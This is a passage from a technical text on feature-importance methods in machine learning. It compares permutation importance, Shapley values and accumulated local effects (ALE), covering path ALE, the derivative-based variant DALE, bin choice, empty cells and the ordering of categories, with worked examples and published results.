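
Conditioning also lowers the scores of correlated features, which Hooker and colleagues call the "compensation effect". Zhu and Apley calculate its size for the model

f = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃

where all three features are standard normal, X₁ and X₂ have correlation ρ, and X₃ is independent of both.

Ordinary shuffling replaces X₁ with an independent draw. The prediction changes by β₁ times the difference between two independent values with variance 1, so the expected squared change is 2β₁². Conditional shuffling draws the new value from the distribution of X₁ given X₂, which has variance 1 − ρ², so the expected squared change is 2β₁²(1 − ρ²).

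Half of this amount, β₁²(1 − ρ²), is the total index, an older measure from the analysis of computer simulations. When the correlation ρ between X₁ and X₂ is 0.9, the total index of X₁ is 0.19β₁², and it approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. If β₁ = 1 and β₃ = 0.5, X₃ has a total index of 0.25 at every ρ. So when ρ exceeds about 0.87, X₁ has a lower total index than X₃, although its coefficient is twice as large.

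Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the gap between a row's prediction and the average prediction among the features. The calculation reveals the row's feature values one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. The marginal version extrapolates because it fills in the unrevealed features from random rows, while the conditional version uses values that fit the revealed ones.

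Suppose β₂ = β₃ = 0, so that the model uses only X₁. If the calculation reveals X₂ first, the expected prediction becomes β₁ρx₂, because X₂ carries information about X₁. If it reveals X₁ first, X₂ adds nothing. X₂ therefore receives the average, β₁ρx₂/2, which has a mean square of ρ²β₁²/4 over the data. The score for X₁ is β₁²(1 − 3ρ²/4). As in an M plot, a feature that the model does not use gets credit for its correlation with one that it does.

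The table shows the scores for β₁ = 1 and β₂ = β₃ = 0.

| ρ | Total index, X₁ | Conditional Shapley, X₁ | Conditional Shapley, unused X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ordinary permutation importance (after halving) and marginal Shapley values give X₁ a score of 1 and X₂ a score of 0 at every correlation. But this calculation assumes f is correct everywhere, so extrapolation does no harm. These scores are less reliable with a fitted forest or network.

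### Turning an ALE curve into a score

Zhu and Apley measure a feature's main effect by the variance of its ALE curve over the data. In the six-point example, the curve's values at the upper bin edges are −0.333, −0.033 and 0.367, with two points in each bin. Their variance is 0.082, and its square root, 0.29, is in the units of the prediction. For a linear model with standardised features, this variance is βⱼ² however correlated the features are, because of additive recovery.

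A flat ALE curve gives a main-effect score of zero even if the feature has a strong interaction. Adding the two-way ALE effects helps, but misses interactions among three or more features. Zhu and Apley address this with path ALE, which uses the separate path curves described earlier (one local effect from each bin, added up) instead of their average. All the paths equal zero at a common value near the feature's mean. The total score is the variance over all the paths and all the data. It equals the main-effect score plus the average spread between the paths, so it is at least as large as the main-effect score and matches it only if the feature has no interactions.

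For Zhu and Apley's interaction example, x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), the main-effect score of x₁ is 1/12, or about 0.083, while the variance of the paths is 1/9, or about 0.111. The difference of 0.028 measures the interaction.

Ranking the local effects by x₂ works only when there are two features. For models with more features, Zhu and Apley propose two ways to choose the paths.

Quantile paths rank the local effects in each bin by size. One path joins the smallest local effect in every bin, the next joins the second smallest, and so on. The ranking is easy to compute, but noise in f inflates the score. If the true effect is additive but irregularities in a forest make each local effect 0.05 too high or too low, the top path gains an extra 0.05 in every bin. After ten bins it is 0.5 too high and the bottom path is 0.5 too low, so the paths spread apart as if there were an interaction.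 Most of these errors would cancel if the paths joined them in random order.

Tree-based paths replace that random order by joining local effects from similar rows. The algorithm chooses one other feature and splits the points in every bin into two halves at that feature's median within the bin. It chooses the feature for which the average local effects of the two halves differ most. It then splits the halves in the same way until each group has one point in every bin, and these points form a path. For x₁ in the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2x₁x₂, the local effect depends only on x₂, so the first split uses x₂. Neighbouring steps on a path then have similar values of x₂, and the order of the noise no longer matters much.

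Neither kind of path needs more predictions than an ordinary ALE curve.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two other scores from the same local effects. The first is half the average squared local effect, which depends heavily on the grid because narrower bins mean smaller steps. For a linear effect and bins of equal width, doubling the number of bins cuts this score to a quarter. The second divides each local effect by the width of its bin before squaring, which gives an average squared slope.

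Borgonovo and colleagues tested the step-based and slope-based scores on Hooker and colleagues' ten-feature example at a correlation of 0.9, taking the conditional score as the truth. By that standard, the correct score of x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The step-based score ranked the features wrongly, and Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation still affects it. The slope-based score gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅. This is wrong by the conditional standard but exactly right by Zhu and Apley's, since all five features have a coefficient of 1.

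### Tests of path ALE

So far, the evidence for path ALE comes from Zhu and Apley's tests of their own method. They used additive recovery as the ground truth and left conditional scores out of the numerical tests because they consider them inappropriate. Their results therefore address extrapolation but not the dispute about conditioning. All scores below are square roots, so they are in the units of the prediction.

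The first comparison reused the diagonal example, with an outcome of x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and neural networks trained on 100 datasets of 200 rows. The correct scores are 0.293 for x₁ and 0.304 for x₂. The tree-based path scores averaged 0.289 and 0.308, with standard deviations of about 0.03. Marginal Shapley scores averaged 0.301 and 0.328, but their standard deviations were 0.067 and 0.132. Permutation scores varied even more.

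The methods differ more in their worst cases than in their averages. In one dataset, permutation importance gave x₁ a score of 0.20 and x₂ a score of 0.93. In another, their Shapley scores were 0.69 and 0.005. The path scores were furthest apart at 0.20 and 0.38. That is still nearly a factor of two for features that should score about the same, probably because the network divided the effect wrongly between them inside the data envelope.

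The next test used 10,000 rows and four features. The outcome contained additive effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ and an interaction between x₁ and x₂, each with the same variance. It didn't depend on x₄. x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9. A neural network, a boosted-tree model and a random forest all had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, close to the maximum that the noise allowed. The table divides the permutation scores by √2 to put them on the same scale.

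| Feature | Correct score | Tree-based paths: network | Tree-based paths: boosted trees | Tree-based paths: forest | Permutation: network | Permutation: boosted trees | Permutation: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| x₂ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| x₃ | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

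Permutation importance is as accurate as path ALE for the network, but for the forest it ranks x₃ above x₂, although x₂ has the larger total effect. Zhu and Apley also generated test data outside the envelope. Both tree models, especially the forest, extrapolated to it much less accurately than the network, which is consistent with the pattern in the table.

Quantile paths did badly on the forest, with scores of 2.17, 2.14, 1.77 and 0.21 for the four features. On the smooth network, they matched the tree-based paths almost exactly.

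The interacting features, x₁ and x₂, were independent in this test, so the results don't cover interactions between correlated features, where even the correct main effect is in dispute.

Zhu and Apley also fitted a network with ten features to the logarithm of hourly rentals in the bicycle data, where the features' true importance is unknown. Path ALE and permutation importance both ranked hour first and working day second, while Shapley scores ranked working day fourth. Working day had a main-effect score of 0.09 but a total score of 0.56 because it interacts with hour: rentals peak at rush hour on working days but not on other days. The ten features include feeling temperature but not temperature, so the test leaves out the hardest case in this dataset.

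Zhu and Apley report a total score for hour of 1.98 with both quantile and tree-based paths, while the permutation score on the same scale is 1.32. Extrapolation seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, which deserves more attention than they give it. A path may instead join steps from different kinds of day, such as the morning rise on a working day and a later rise at the weekend, and add up to a larger swing than any real day has. Quantile paths join steps this way by design whenever different rows have the largest local effects in different bins. Tree-based paths should do it less, but here they gave the same score.

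On a laptop, path ALE took less than a second per feature with quantile paths and two to three seconds with tree-based paths. Permutation importance took between ten seconds and a minute, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes. The permutation times are for 50 shuffles, but common software defaults to five, which would take roughly one to six seconds, about the same as tree-based paths.

### Is extrapolation worse than understated importance?

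Hooker and colleagues prefer a score that understates correlated features to one that depends on predictions in empty regions. An extrapolated score can differ greatly between a true function and a good model of it, but the conditional scores in their simulations didn't have this discrepancy. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo and colleagues, illustrates the danger with a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, fitted to data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so if these are squared errors, as in the paper's theory, the model with one shuffled column did far worse than predicting the average value everywhere. Restricting the shuffling to realistic values reduced the increase in error to 0.72.

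Zhu and Apley reply that understating importance is just as serious. If two features have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation, their effects nearly cancel in the data, so any method that divides the variance of the predictions between them gives both a score near zero. Someone who can later control the two features separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

This argument is strong if the purpose is to describe f, but weaker if it is to learn about the world, because the data may not contain enough information to separate the effects of two nearly identical features. Low conditional scores for both features reflect this limitation, whereas their ALE scores depend on how the model happened to divide the effect between them. In the earlier simulations at a correlation of 0.99, that division was often wrong.

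Hooker and colleagues accept that low scores can mislead and suggest removing correlated features together, then retraining the model. If the model gets much worse when both temperature columns are removed but not when only one is, the pair matters and the columns are interchangeable, which no score for a single feature can show.

### Should importance measure error or predictions?

The other disagreement would remain even if the features were independent, because permutation importance measures a change in error while ALE scores measure a change in predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that with squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, permutation importance equals the average squared change in the prediction. The distinction therefore matters for imperfect models, such as the forest trained on random numbers.

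Zhu and Apley take the model f as given and argue that a poor fit is a problem with the model, not the score. Hooker and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of importance in the true relationship, and explicitly exclude the "model audit", in which the analyst only wants to summarise a fixed model.

The two uses favour different scores. A bank's auditor who asks whether a lending model responds to postcode should prefer an ALE score, which is zero for a feature that the model ignores and doesn't shrink just because postcode correlates with income. A clinic deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test needs to know how much accuracy its model would lose without the test. Drop-and-relearn measures that loss directly, and the shape of the test's ALE curve is irrelevant to the decision.

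## When does ALE still extrapolate?

ALE stays closer to the data than partial dependence or permutation importance because it moves each point only to the edges of its own bin. The moved point can still fall outside the data envelope if the bin is wide or if the features nearly duplicate each other. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026), which applies ALE to random forests, rightly claims only that the method "limits evaluation of poorly represented feature combinations".

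### Bin width and the spread of the data

Whether a move is too long depends on how much the data vary in that direction. In the near-diagonal example, the x₁ values of points with the same x₂ have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which I'll call the spread.

The table shows the effect of the number of bins for the 200 points, away from the ends of the diagonal. The last column gives the share of moved points whose x₁ and x₂ differ by more than two spreads. Among the original points, this share is about 5%.

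| Bins | Typical bin width | Points per bin | Moved points more than two spreads out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 40 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 4 | 5% |

With 10 bins, a point moves by up to 0.1, or 1.4 times the spread, and some extrapolation remains. With 50 bins, the moved points are almost as close to the diagonal as the original ones, but each bin's average is noisier because it covers only four points. In this example, 20 bins are enough to get most of the benefit.

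Quantile bins differ in width, so ALE limits extrapolation better in some parts of the curve than in others. Suppose two normal features have a correlation of 0.9, and we use 2,000 rows and 50 bins. Measured in standard deviations of x₁, the spread of x₁ at a fixed value of the other feature is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. Bins in the middle are only about 0.05 wide, but the last one runs from 2.05 to the largest value, which is typically about 3.4. Its 40 points have an average x₁ of about 2.4, so ALE raises them by 1.0 on average to reach the upper edge, more than twice the spread. The ends of the curve can therefore involve a lot of extrapolation even when the middle involves almost none.

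With more than two features, extrapolation depends on how much x₁ varies among rows with similar values of all the other features. For normal features this spread is σ√(1 − R²), where σ is the standard deviation of x₁ and R² comes from a linear regression of x₁ on the others. It can be smaller than any single correlation suggests. In Selbæk and Hammer's simulation, where every pair of the eight features had a correlation of 0.85, holding one other feature fixed reduces the spread to 0.53σ, and holding all seven fixed reduces it to 0.41σ.

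Some features can't be changed in small steps. The number of rooms in a house takes only whole values, and *R/ALEPlot.R*, the main source file of Apley and Zhu's R package, uses observed values as bin edges and drops duplicates. If every whole number is an edge, the model evaluates each three-room house with the room count set to two and then to three, no matter how many bins the analyst requests.

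A feature with two values is the extreme case. If a column records sex as 0 or 1, ALE has one bin and evaluates the model on every row at both values, which can create impossible rows such as pregnant men. The average difference is exactly the PD difference, so ALE offers no protection against extrapolation here.

### Identical features

If x₂ equals x₁ in every row, x₁ has no spread at a given value of x₂, so every point that ALE moves leaves the line on which the data lie. Narrower bins shorten the move but don't prevent this.

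Narrower bins also can't reduce the ambiguity that arises when x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row. The functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ then give the same predictions, so no test on such data can distinguish them, but their ALE curves for x₁ have slopes of 1, 2 and 0. The slope that the analyst sees depends on which function the learning algorithm happened to find. Chang and Chang's simulations show a milder form of this ambiguity, with nearly identical features.

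### Derivatives instead of steps

The derivative method of Gkolemis and colleagues, described earlier as a faster way to compute ALE curves, also removes the moves altogether. They call it differential accumulated local effects (DALE). Before centring, the curve is

DALE₁(x₁) = Σₖ wₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ ∂f/∂x₁(xᵢ)

where wₖ is the width of bin k, the inner sum runs over the nₖ points in that bin, and the outer sum stops at the bin that contains x₁. The bin width affects how many slopes the analyst averages together, but not where the model is evaluated.

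Gkolemis and colleagues show ALE failing as the bins widen. In their first example, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10 and x₂ equals x₁. The model is x₁x₂ wherever the two features differ by less than 0.5, and departs rapidly from x₁x₂ outside this band. Within the band, the local effect of x₁ is x₂, so the average slope in the first of K equal bins is 5/K. DALE recovers this for any K, because all the data points lie inside the band. ALE is also correct with 20 bins, since each bin is 0.5 wide and moving points to the bin edges keeps them within the band. With 10 bins, half of the moved points land outside it, and with 5 bins three quarters do.

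This example uses a formula for f, so the derivative on the line has a definite value. A model trained on such data could still learn x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ or 2x₂, which are all equal on the line. DALE never evaluates a point off the line, but the derivative with respect to x₁ alone measures change in a direction that leads off it.

The second example adds noise. The model is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ when x₁ and x₂ are close, with a quadratic term that takes over when they are further apart. The x₁ values cluster around five numbers, x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, and x₃ is independent noise with a variance of 10. The true ALE curve is ½x₁² plus a constant, but the individual slopes, x₂ + x₃, vary widely. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by the variance of the true curve, so a flat line at the mean would score 1.

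| Bins | ALE | DALE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.42 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 22.09 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 4.97 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

ALE is inaccurate here at all of these bin counts. With few bins it extrapolates, and with many bins each average contains too few points to cancel the noise from x₃. DALE is also noisy with many bins, but it doesn't extrapolate with few, so it does well with five bins or fewer.

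Gkolemis and colleagues designed this example to amplify extrapolation, so we can't infer much about ordinary models from the size of the gap. DALE's good result with very wide bins also depends on the gentle shape of the true curve. One bin can only give a straight line, which fits ½x₁² with an error of about 0.06 if x₁ is evenly spread but would fit a curve with several peaks much worse.

The real-data comparison of ALE and DALE used the bicycle data and a deep neural network. For most features, the two methods gave nearly the same curves with 200 bins, and using fewer bins changed little. The one exception was hour of the day, where ALE's error, taking the 200-bin curve as the truth, rose from 0.04 with 100 bins to 0.43 with 50 and 0.83 with 15, while DALE's never exceeded 0.09.

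Gkolemis and colleagues attribute ALE's errors to extrapolation, but the reference curve makes this doubtful. Hour has only 24 distinct values, so at least 176 of the reference's 200 bins contain no data, and the curve reflects the network's behavior very close to whole hours. DALE also measures only this behavior. With 25 bins, ALE compares predictions almost an hour apart. The network was trained only on whole hours, so its slope at exactly 8:00 need not match the change in predicted rentals from 8:00 to 9:00. The test shows that the two methods disagree, but not which one is closer to the change in predicted rentals from one hour to the next.

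DALE has no bias if the model is linear in the plotted feature within each bin. Otherwise, the slopes at the data points may not represent the whole bin. A difference between the bin's two edges includes every change in between, even a sudden one.

DALE is much faster than ALE when there are many features. With 100,000 rows and a network with six hidden layers, ALE took almost a minute for 20 features and 15 minutes for 100, while DALE took a few seconds in each case. For a single feature of the bicycle data, ALE was slightly faster, taking 0.85 seconds to DALE's 1.17. *RHALE* (2023), which builds on DALE, notes that DALE also lets the analyst change the bins without recomputing any local effects.

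DALE's main limit is that it needs a differentiable model, which rules out trees. Gkolemis and colleagues mention approximating the derivative with a small step around each point, but this loses the speed advantage. It doesn't work for trees either, because most small steps cross no split and give a slope of zero, while the few that cross one give enormous slopes. Users of tree models have to rely on ordinary ALE and keep the bins narrow.

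### Empty cells in two-way plots

A two-way ALE plot moves each point to the four corners of its cell, which can take it further from the data than a one-way plot does. In the near-diagonal example with 10 bins per feature, the cell where x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.4 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5 contains real points, but at its upper left corner the features differ by 0.2, almost three times the spread.

Many other cells contain no points. With 10 bins per feature, about two thirds of the 100 cells are empty. With 50 bins, at least 2,300 of the 2,500 cells are empty, because there are only 200 points. One-way plots avoid this problem because every quantile bin contains data.

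Empty cells affect the surface even in the region with data. The surface at (0.9, 0.9) is a running sum over all the cells below and to the left, which include both empty corners of the square. The software has to put some number in each empty cell, and Apley and Zhu accept that this is unavoidable.

Their article recommends averaging the ten nearest non-empty cells, or fewer if those already contain a tenth of the data, with each cell weighted by its number of points. The article says that their package does this, but the code in *R/ALEPlot.R* copies the value of the nearest non-empty cell. A newer R package for ALE reproduces this rule in *R/ALEPlot_compatibility.R*. The older package also colours empty cells like all the others by default, and draws black rectangles over them only if the user changes a setting.

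Apley and Zhu prove that changing the value in an empty cell outside the convex hull of the data does not change the final surface anywhere inside the hull. The convex hull is the region that a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose.

The proof sketch covers one arrangement of negatively correlated points, but the reasoning also works for the diagonal. Suppose the software adds 1 to an empty cell whose lower left corner is at (0.2, 0.7).

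1. The running sum rises by 1 wherever x₁ > 0.2 and x₂ > 0.7. This includes the upper part of the diagonal, where there are data.
2. Points with x₂ near 0.7 also have x₁ near 0.7, so they are all to the right of 0.2. The surface's one-way ALE curve for x₂ therefore rises by 1 at 0.7.
3. Points with x₁ near 0.2 have x₂ near 0.2, well below 0.7, so the one-way curve for x₁ doesn't change.
4. Subtracting the one-way curves removes the extra 1 along the diagonal. It leaves −1 only where x₁ ≤ 0.2 and x₂ > 0.7, and there are no data there.

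The theorem doesn't cover holes inside the hull, such as the middle of a ring. Suppose the software fills an empty cell at the centre with a value that is too high by 1. The running sum is then 1 too high in the upper right quarter of the ring. Near the vertical line through the centre, half of the points are at the top of the ring and half at the bottom, so the one-way curve for x₁ rises by ½, as does the curve for x₂. After subtraction and centring, the surface is ¼ too high in the upper right and lower left quarters and ¼ too low in the other two. An analyst would see an interaction that the software created. A curved band of points has the same problem, because its hull includes the empty area inside the bend.

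The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the surface is accurate. Colours outside the hull still depend on the filling rule, and the model may be extrapolating at the corners of sparse cells along the edge of the data. Apley and Zhu suggest drawing the data points on the plot so that readers can see where data support the surface. Their proof that the two-way estimate converges assumes that the pair of features can take every combination of values in the rectangle, so it doesn't apply to data that form a ring or to two identical features.

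### Categories need an order

ALE adds up differences between neighbouring values, but categories such as city districts have no natural order, so the software must choose one. For each pair of neighbouring categories, it then gives each row the other category's label and averages the changes in the prediction. The plot shows the running sum of these averages as bars.

ALE still extrapolates when the categories of a feature are badly ordered. Suppose a model predicts rent per square metre from the district and size of a flat. District A has 10 small flats, B has 30 large ones and C has 10 small ones. For any flat, the model predicts the same rent in A as in B. In C, it predicts €1 more for small flats and €1 less for large ones. The second prediction is an extrapolation because C has no large flats.

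In alphabetical order, the step from A to B is 0. The step from B to C is −0.5, the average of −1 for each of B's 30 large flats and +1 for each of C's 10 small ones, so the plot shows C as cheaper than A. If the order instead puts A next to C, all 20 rows in the step between them are small flats. The plot then shows C as €1 more expensive than A, which is what the model predicts for the flats that exist there.

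Reordering the districts doesn't always prevent extrapolation. In the order A, C, B, the last step is +0.5, which puts B €1.50 above A even though the model predicts the same rent in both. B's flats are unlike those of any other district, so at least one step has to extrapolate wherever B is placed in the order.

Apley and Zhu choose the order by comparing the categories' other features:

1. For each pair of categories and each other numerical feature, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
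2. For each other categorical feature, add up the absolute differences in the shares of its categories and halve the total.
3. Add the distances over all the other features.
4. Use multidimensional scaling, which places the categories on a line so that the gaps between them match these distances as well as possible. Their positions on the line give the order.

In one illustration, a feature has eight categories, A to H. In alphabetical order, the step from D to E requires severe extrapolation because a second feature has very different values in those two categories. Reordering the categories so that similar ones are side by side requires much less extrapolation.

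This method measures distance one feature at a time, so two districts can have a distance of zero even if large flats are old in one and new in the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also can't exceed 1. Three districts with flats of 30–40, 50–60 and 150–200 m² are all at distance 1 from each other, so the distances don't show that the first two are the most alike. The method is therefore least informative when the categories barely overlap, which is when extrapolation is worst.

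The order of a feature's categories can reverse the direction of an ALE effect. Fritz, in *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, fitted a support vector machine to 2,053 flats in Munich to predict rent per square metre from size, number of rooms, year of construction and one of 25 districts. For the same model, the ALE plot showed an increase from district 1 to district 12 when the districts were ordered by similarity, but a decrease when they were ordered by number.

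If the model were additive in district, the order would make no difference, by additive recovery. The reversal therefore means that the fitted model contains interactions between district and the other features. These interactions are either real or appear only where the model extrapolates.

Fritz concludes that readers can interpret the difference between two neighbouring bars, but not the absolute heights of the bars. The difference between bars further apart depends on the rows in every category between them. Fritz recommends keeping the natural order of categories that have one, such as levels of education. This order makes the plot easier to read, but it doesn't guarantee that neighbouring categories have similar rows.

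## How should the bins be chosen?

ALE moves each point to the edges of its bin, and narrow bins keep the moved points inside the region the data cover. The method calculates one average difference per bin, so the curve is a straight line within each bin, and wide bins flatten any bend in the model. Narrower bins let the curve follow the model more closely but leave fewer points to average in each bin.

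In a chapter of the LMU Munich book *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Fritz studied this trade-off with five small experiments. Each uses a known formula in place of a fitted model and computes the curves with iml, an R package that places bin boundaries at the feature's quantiles.

### Wide bins flatten the curve

Discretisation bias, the error from using finite bins, grows with bin width. In the middle of a bin of width w, the gap between a smooth curve and the straight line joining its values at the bin's edges is about w²/8 times the curve's second derivative. Halving the width therefore cuts the gap to about a quarter.

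In the first experiment, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10, x₂ lies within 3 of x₁, and the function is (x₁ − 4)(x₁ − 5)(x₁ − 6) + x₂³. The correct ALE curve for x₁ is the first term, which rises steeply from −120 to about 0, is almost flat around 5, and rises steeply again to 120. Fritz drew 100 points and computed the curve with 2, 3, 5 and 10 bins. If the edges are evenly spaced, the w²/8 rule implies the errors in the table for the middle of the first bin.

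| Bins | Bin width | Error in the middle of the first bin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 47 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.4 |

With two bins, the ALE plot was a single straight line, because the correct curve passes through −120, 0 and 120 at the three edges. An analyst would conclude that x₁ has a constant effect, although the curve is almost flat in the middle. Three bins gave a good fit in the middle, five left visible errors only in the outer bins, and ten looked reasonable everywhere.

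This function has no interaction between x₁ and x₂, so the estimate is exact at the bin edges and biased only between them. With an interaction, the estimate can be wrong at the edges too, because the method applies the average local effect of the rows in a bin to the bin's whole width, and those rows are often unevenly spread across it.

The model is again the product x₁x₂, now with two normal features at a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 rows and 50 quantile bins. The last bin runs from x₁ = 2.05 to about 3.4, but most of its rows are near the lower edge, so their x₂ averages only about 2.2. The estimated rise across the bin is therefore about 1.35 × 2.2 ≈ 2.9, while the correct curve, ½ × 0.9 × (x₁² − 1), rises by 3.3. The plot rises about a tenth too little in this bin, even if the average x₂ is right.

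### Narrow bins average too few points

The second experiment multiplies the two parts instead of adding them, so f = (x₁ − 4)(x₁ − 5)(x₁ − 6)x₂³, again with 100 points. The local effect of x₁ is now proportional to x₂³, so the estimate for a bin depends on which rows fall into it. The correct curve rises by about 7,300 between 0 and 7.5 and by about 88,500 between 7.5 and 10.

Fritz found that five or more bins gave reasonable estimates up to x₁ = 7.5. Above that, 10 bins gave the best curve, and using more made it worse. With 25 bins, each average covers only four rows. Around x₁ = 9, x₂ ranges from 6 to 12, so x₂³ ranges from 216 to 1,728. If the four rows in a bin have high x₂ values, the bin effect is much too large, and the running sum carries the error to the right-hand end of the curve.

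Using ten bins also adds error here. In the last bin, the straight line is about 5,300 above the correct curve at the midpoint, while with 25 bins the gap is about 1,000. Still, on this dataset the noise from small bins caused more error than the bias from wide ones.

A single dataset could give this ranking by luck, so Fritz drew 50 datasets and recorded the highest and lowest estimates at each value of x₁ for 10, 25 and 50 bins. The gap grew with x₁ for all three bin counts and was wider with more bins, mainly for x₁ between 7 and 10. This shows that more bins add scatter, but not that 10 bins is a good choice for other functions.

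### A fast oscillation

In the third experiment, the best number of bins varies along the curve. The function is sin(10x₁) · x₂, where x₁ is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and x₂ again lies within 3 of x₁. The correct curve is x₁ sin(10x₁) + cos(10x₁)/10. (Fritz mistakenly prints sin(x₁) in the first term.) The curve completes an oscillation every 0.63 units, or about 30 between 0 and 20.

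Fritz used 1,000 points and tried three numbers of bins:

- With 20 bins, the pattern disappeared except for one peak just left of the mean. Even in the centre, where the quantile bins are narrowest, they are about 0.38 wide, which is fewer than two bins per oscillation.
- With 100 bins, the estimate was reasonable between 6 and 14. The central bins are about 0.08 wide, or eight per oscillation. The last bin starts at about 17 and covers some four oscillations, so the plot has a straight line there.
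- With 1,000 bins, each holding a single point, the region of good estimates was wider, but the ends were still wrong. Near the mean, the curve was slightly less accurate than with 100 bins.

Fritz warns against reading too much into the failure at the ends, because a learning algorithm is unlikely to produce such a fine pattern from so few rows. But the central result also applies to ordinary models, because a bend narrower than a bin can't appear in the plot.

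### Models that jump

Predictions from trees and forests change in jumps. An ALE plot shows each jump as a ramp as wide as the bin that contains it, so a reader can't tell from the plot whether the model has a ramp or a jump there.

The fourth experiment shows a worse outcome. The function is 10 when x₁ is between 4.9 and 5.1 and 0 everywhere else, with 100 points spread evenly between 0 and 10. Fritz found no effect with 20 or 30 bins. The jump up and the jump down both fell inside one bin, so every row in that bin was evaluated at edges where the function is 0. With 50 and 100 bins, at least one edge fell between 4.9 and 5.1, and the bump appeared in the plot.

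Only two of the 100 points lay in that interval. With 50 bins, each bin also holds two points, so the plot would have missed the bump if both points in the interval had shared a bin. A coarser plot can also show the bump by chance. With 20 evenly spaced bins, the edges are 0.5 apart, so one falls in an interval of width 0.2 about two times in five. A PD plot computed at the same edge values would have missed the bump as well.

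In the fifth experiment, the jumps depend on x₂. Fritz divides the square where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 10 into nine equal blocks, each with a constant prediction. When x₁ crosses 3.33, the prediction rises by 3 if x₂ is in the middle third of its range and falls by 2 otherwise. When x₁ crosses 6.67, the prediction falls by 3 if x₂ is in the middle third and rises by 1 otherwise.

Apley and Zhu's definition with shrinking bins covers jumps, so such a function does have a correct ALE curve, although Fritz holds that a theoretical curve makes no sense for it because it has no derivative. At both crossings, half of the rows have an x₂ in the middle third, so the curve should step up by ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 and then down by ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

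The estimated steps changed with the number of bins. With 5 bins they were small and spread over wide ramps, and with 10 they were larger. With 20 bins, five rows determined the first step, and all five happened to have an x₂ in the middle third, so the step came out as 3, six times too high. With 50 bins, two rows determined the second step, which came out as −3 instead of the correct −1. The curve then returned to its starting level, as if moving x₁ from the low end to the high end had no average effect. If one of those two rows had had a slightly higher x₂, the step would have been correct.

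Estimating a step function requires narrow bins to locate the jump and many rows in those bins to measure its height. For a small tree, an analyst can partly meet both requirements by listing the values at which the tree splits on the feature and putting the bin edges halfway between neighbouring splits. Each bin then contains one jump and as many rows as possible. A forest of 1,000 trees has too many split values for this method.

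### Quantiles or equal widths?

Quantile bins hold about equal numbers of rows, but their widths can differ greatly. For example, *ALE plots with python*, the guide to the Python package PyALE, uses 1,000 diamonds and five bins to compute the ALE curve for weight in carats in a random forest that predicts price.

| Bin (carats) | Width | Diamonds | Rise in predicted price | Rise per carat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
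| 0.23 to 0.35 | 0.12 | 203 | 88 | 700 |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.20 | 204 | 390 | 2,000 |
| 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.35 | 213 | 1,420 | 4,100 |
| 0.90 to 1.14 | 0.24 | 182 | 1,345 | 5,600 |
| 1.14 to 3.00 | 1.86 | 198 | 2,946 | 1,600 |

The last of the five bins covers two thirds of the range. The plot shows a steep rise up to 1.14 carats and then a long, gentler line. The slope of that line is an average over the whole bin, so it doesn't show that an extra carat adds less to the price throughout the bin. The predicted price may keep rising steeply up to 1.5 or 2 carats and then level off. The forest also uses the stone's length, width and depth, so changing a stone's weight from 1.2 to 3.00 carats without increasing its dimensions is an extrapolation.

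With equal-width bins, the number of rows per bin varies. For 2,000 normally distributed values between −3.4 and 3.4, 50 equal bins are each about 0.14 wide. A central bin holds about 108 rows, while the outermost ones hold about one row each, and some may be empty. The discretisation bias no longer grows in the tails, but the averages there are very noisy. Because the software subtracts the mean over all rows, a large error in a sparse bin at the left end mostly shifts that end of the plot and barely changes the rest.

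An empty bin has no average, so the software needs a rule for handling it. The Python library alibi merges it with a neighbour and prints a warning, according to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.ale*.

Repeated values are mainly a problem for quantile bins. Suppose a column records insurance claims, 62% of the rows are zero, and the analyst asks for 20 bins. The first 13 of the 21 edges are all zero. The iml code in *Effect of a feature on predictions* drops duplicate edges, which leaves eight bins. The first bin runs from zero to the 65% quantile and contains 65% of the data, nearly all of it zeros. The curve's first segment shows how predictions change when people with no claims are given a few. The other seven bins share the remaining 35% of the rows.

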